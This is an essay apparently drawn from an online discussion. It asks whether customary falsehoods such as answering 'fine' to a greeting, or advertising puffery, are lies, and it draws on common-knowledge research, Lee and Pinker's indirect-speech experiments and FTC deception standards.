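When a messenger told the baker the price but didn't tell the butcher, about 10% of participants chose the buns. When both knew the price but it wasn't common knowledge, just under half did. When a loudspeaker announced it to everyone, about 90% did.

### Advertising and the greeting

Taylor argued that nearly everyone knows advertisements are deceptive, yet an advertisement that said "I am lying to you right now" would be jarring. She took this as a sign that the deception isn't common knowledge. gjm conceded that she might be right about advertising, but thought the greeting was different.

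A jarring sentence isn't a reliable sign, though. If an actor stopped in the middle of *Hamlet* to say he wasn't really a prince, the remark would jar too, even though everyone in the theatre knows it.

A more revealing test is what would happen if someone other than the speaker announced the convention. A theatre could print in the programme that the actors don't mean what they say, and the play would go on as before, but a company that printed "some of these claims are false" under all its advertisements would probably lose customers.

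Whether gjm is right about the greeting depends on how people come to have common knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that people infer it from events they witness openly together. In one of their stories, Edward and his neighbour Sally both see a car crash in front of them. Participants who read about public events like this one were 88% confident on average that the characters knew what had happened, and still 73% confident about beliefs with six levels of "he knows that she knows".

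People often hear others answer "fine" in public, but hearing the answer doesn't show them that it is false. They learn about false answers largely from giving them, and that knowledge is private. Jokes and charity campaigns have made it more public, so the custom of falsely answering "fine" may well be common knowledge in some groups.

People can also easily overestimate how much others share their understanding. De Freitas and colleagues asked whether characters in stories would be justified in holding beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. For public events, 63% of answers were yes, but so were 23% of answers about stories in which one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. Someone who knows the greeting script well could likewise overestimate how well others know it.

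gjm can reasonably ask for a looser standard than strict common knowledge. *Beyond unison*, a paper on group music-making, describes one called common p-belief. Everyone thinks something at least p likely, thinks it at least p likely that everyone else does, and so on. When p is close to 1, people behave in much the same way as they would with common knowledge. For example, the hunter Calliope needs to be only 87.5% sure that Artemis will hunt stag before she does best to join in. A few uninformed listeners therefore don't prevent a greeting from working as a convention, but they can still believe something false.

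*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* quotes an executive from *Moral Mazes*, a book about corporate managers. The executive admitted to lying all the time and asked, "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" By Sobel's definition it is a lie, because the accepted meaning of the words is still false. Whether it deceives anyone depends on who "everyone" includes. All the managers in a company might know that its forecasts are inflated while its customers and investors don't.

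The managers keep lying, which suggests that somebody still believes them but doesn't prove it. In Kartik's model, listeners see through every exaggeration below the top of the scale, but speakers can't stop exaggerating because listeners would take an honest claim as a sign that the truth was worse.

### Why people hint

People sometimes try to keep something from becoming common knowledge even when both sides understand it. Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, explain why using the example of a driver pulled over for speeding. He could offer the officer a bribe openly, or hint at one by saying it might be best to "take care of that here". The table uses prices from one of their experiments: $50 for the bribe, $100 for the ticket and $500 for an arrest.

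| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average if half are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Offers a bribe openly | $50 | $500 | $275 |
| Hints at a bribe | $50 | $100 | $75 |

Hinting at a bribe helps a driver only if an honest officer needs to be surer than a corrupt one before acting. A corrupt officer might take the money if he is 80% sure the driver is offering it, while an honest one might want to be 99% sure before making an arrest. The driver should choose a remark that makes either officer about 90% sure. If both acted at the same level of certainty, the driver would do best to offer the bribe openly when fewer than 11% of officers were honest, and otherwise to say nothing.

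This doesn't explain hints that fool nobody. Suppose that after a date a man invites a woman up to see his etchings, and she says no. She knows what he meant, and he knows that she has turned him down. But she may wonder whether he understood her refusal, and he may wonder whether she thinks he did. Since his proposition isn't common knowledge, they can carry on as friends. That would be harder if he had asked her outright for sex.

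Lee and Pinker first tested when people prefer to be indirect by asking 114 people to choose what a character would say in various situations. Participants chose an indirect wording 91% of the time for a sexual advance, 86% for a threat and 58% for a bribe. For a request to a colleague for help with a statistical analysis, they chose one only 21% to 34% of the time, even when the favour was large and the colleague was a superior the character hardly knew. They preferred an apologetic but direct request, so indirectness doesn't seem to be just a stronger form of politeness.

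The next experiment's analysis included 23 students, who imagined driving through a country where many police officers took bribes. They generally chose vaguer wordings when more officers were honest. But many were still somewhat vague even when they knew every officer was corrupt, which the prices alone can't explain.

In the third experiment, 31 students judged what the characters would believe about each other. All but one were 100% certain that an officer would recognize an open offer of $50 as a bribe. For a thinly veiled offer, the most common answer was 99%. Lee and Pinker think this tiny gap matters because people treat complete certainty as the point at which they have to respond. But the answer sheet listed 99% and 100% as separate choices, which may have encouraged participants to distinguish them.

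Participants also judged how sure the officer would be that the driver knew he had understood, and so on through further levels. Certainty stayed near 100% for the open offer but fell with each level for the hints. Part of this fall occurred because Lee and Pinker multiplied the answers for the higher levels together, so three answers of 90%, for example, give 73%. But participants could have rated the higher levels as certain for the hints too, as they did for the open offer.

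Lee and Pinker predicted that a hint would become less clear as people passed it on. Instead, participants thought that a friend who later heard about the man's invitation would be surer of what he meant than the woman was, though still not certain.

### Keeping one person's trouble out of common knowledge

Lee and Pinker's theory is about requests, but it also helps explain why people say they are "fine". Even if the custom is common knowledge, as gjm claimed, a particular woman's trouble may not be. Her acquaintance may have heard rumours about her job, and she may suspect that he has. If she says "fine", they can both carry on as if he had heard nothing, whereas he would have to respond if she said "I'm about to lose my job".

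This gives Taylor a better explanation for the awkwardness of a true answer. The two people may be keeping up a pretense that things are fine, though neither believes it. This also fits Achmiz's idea that people fear becoming responsible, because the acquaintance can't easily ignore the true answer when she knows he has heard it.

An experiment by Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker supports the link between common knowledge and discomfort. The Association for Psychological Science reports that participants sang Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to a panel of judges on a screen, not knowing that the judges were prerecorded. Participants always believed the judges were listening, but they were much more embarrassed when they thought the judges knew the singer could see them than when they thought the judges didn't know. By analogy, telling an acquaintance about a lost job may be awkward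 even if he already knows.

The closest parallel to "fine" in Lee and Pinker's paper may be the insincere invitation. A host says "you must stay for dinner", and the guest understands that he should decline. Lee and Pinker point out that the host must leave some doubt about what she means, so there is always a chance the guest will accept. A woman who says "fine" to end a conversation similarly risks that her listener will believe her.

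### Listeners who don't know the custom

Linguists call talk like "How are you?" phatic, as The Last Word on Nothing's *How are you?* mentions, meaning that its purpose is to maintain contact between people rather than to exchange information. This isn't clear from the words themselves, so a young child or a newcomer who learned English from a textbook could easily take both the question and the answer literally.

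Expectations seem to vary even among people who have lived with the custom all their lives, so it is risky to assume that everyone hears "I'm fine" the same way. About four in ten people in the I'm Fine survey didn't say they expected a lie, though some of them may have been thinking of their own friends.

The woman can often tell when a listener may not know the custom. If a new colleague has just arrived from abroad and looks relieved to hear that she is fine, she can't defend her answer by saying that nobody takes it seriously, though that defense may work with her old colleagues.

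### How advertising law treats a mixed audience

An advertiser can't adapt a claim to each listener in this way, so the law has to decide whose understanding counts. American law used to be very protective of consumers. *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* quotes a court that said the law existed for a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Until 1983, a claim counted as deceptive if it had a "capacity to deceive".

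The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this law, then set out a narrower test in a policy statement to Congress (FTC, 1983). An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and the misleading claim or omission is material, meaning roughly that it is likely to affect their decisions. The FTC considers how a reasonable member of the target group would understand the claim, so it judges an advertisement aimed at children by how a reasonable child would understand it.

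A claim can fail this test even if most people see through it. Tushnet (2019) notes in *On Puffery* that almost any court would grant relief if an advertisement deceived or confused 25% of consumers. That figure excludes confusion the advertisement didn't cause. If 35% of people who saw a claim misunderstood the product, and 10% of a comparison group misunderstood it after seeing an advertisement without the claim, the claim would account for the difference of 25 percentage points.

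The law makes an exception for "puffery", obvious exaggeration such as "the best coffee in the world". The justification is that consumers treat such claims as meaningless, which is close to gjm's argument about "fine". Tushnet reports a scholar's objection that this was not the original reason for the rule. Under the older law of fraud, buyers had a remedy if they couldn't verify a seller's claims. Modern consumers can't investigate most of the claims they see, so the scholar considers the present rule unsuitable for mass advertising.

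The objection shows a weakness in relying on what everyone supposedly knows. A court that declares a claim meaningless may never find out whether some buyers believed it. If courts applied the 25% standard to "fine", they would have to ask how many listeners take it as a report and whether the word affects what those listeners do, which it often doesn't.

### Testing a convention

The greeting and the advertisement suggest three questions to ask about any customary falsehood. Would the practice survive if someone announced it? Does the speaker gain from listeners who don't know about it? Can a listener who wants the truth get it by asking again?

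| Practice | Survives an announcement? | Gains from the uninformed? | Truth available on request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor's lines in a play | Yes | No | Yes |
| An advertisement with false claims | Probably not | Yes | Rarely |
| "Fine" as a greeting | Yes | No | Usually |
| "Fine" to avoid questions | Probably | Sometimes | From some people |
| "Fine" to obtain a loan | No | Yes | No |

Some evidence suggests that the custom of saying "fine" doesn't depend on secrecy. British charities have publicized that people often say they're fine when they aren't, yet 32% of people in Mind's 2024 poll still answered "fine thanks", though the campaigns won't have reached everyone.

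However, a practice that survives an announcement may still be harmful. Like the builder's clients, people learn from an announcement how reliable a kind of statement is, but not which statements are false.

Asking who gains is a better way to distinguish these cases. In Stanford Graduate School of Business's *When Do Advertisers Tell the Truth?*, Pedro Gardete describes companies that advertise products deserving a 1 or 2 out of 10 as a 3 or 4. He found that some couldn't stay in business otherwise, because customers who knew the true quality would never enter the shop. A woman who says she is fine only to return a greeting gets the same result whether or not her listener knows the custom, but if she says it to get a loan, she needs him to believe her.

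But a speaker can gain from a listener's ignorance without meaning to. The new colleague who takes her "fine" literally asks no more questions, and the speaker may be glad of that even though she was only being polite. A fairer test is whether she would still have said "fine" to a listener who knew the custom.

The greeting differs most clearly from advertising in that the listener can ask again. An advertisement can't answer a follow-up question, and a seller may just repeat the claim. A friend who asks "How are you actually?" will often get a true answer, or at least "I'd rather not talk about it", which also corrects the false impression. Some listeners don't want the full truth. *Reflections on 4 years of meta honesty*, an account of trying to follow Yudkowsky's rule, describes friends and relatives who would be annoyed or sad to hear it.

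This test's weakness is that people ask again only if they suspect something. The new colleague who takes "fine" literally has no reason to ask again, so the option of getting a true answer that way protects him least.
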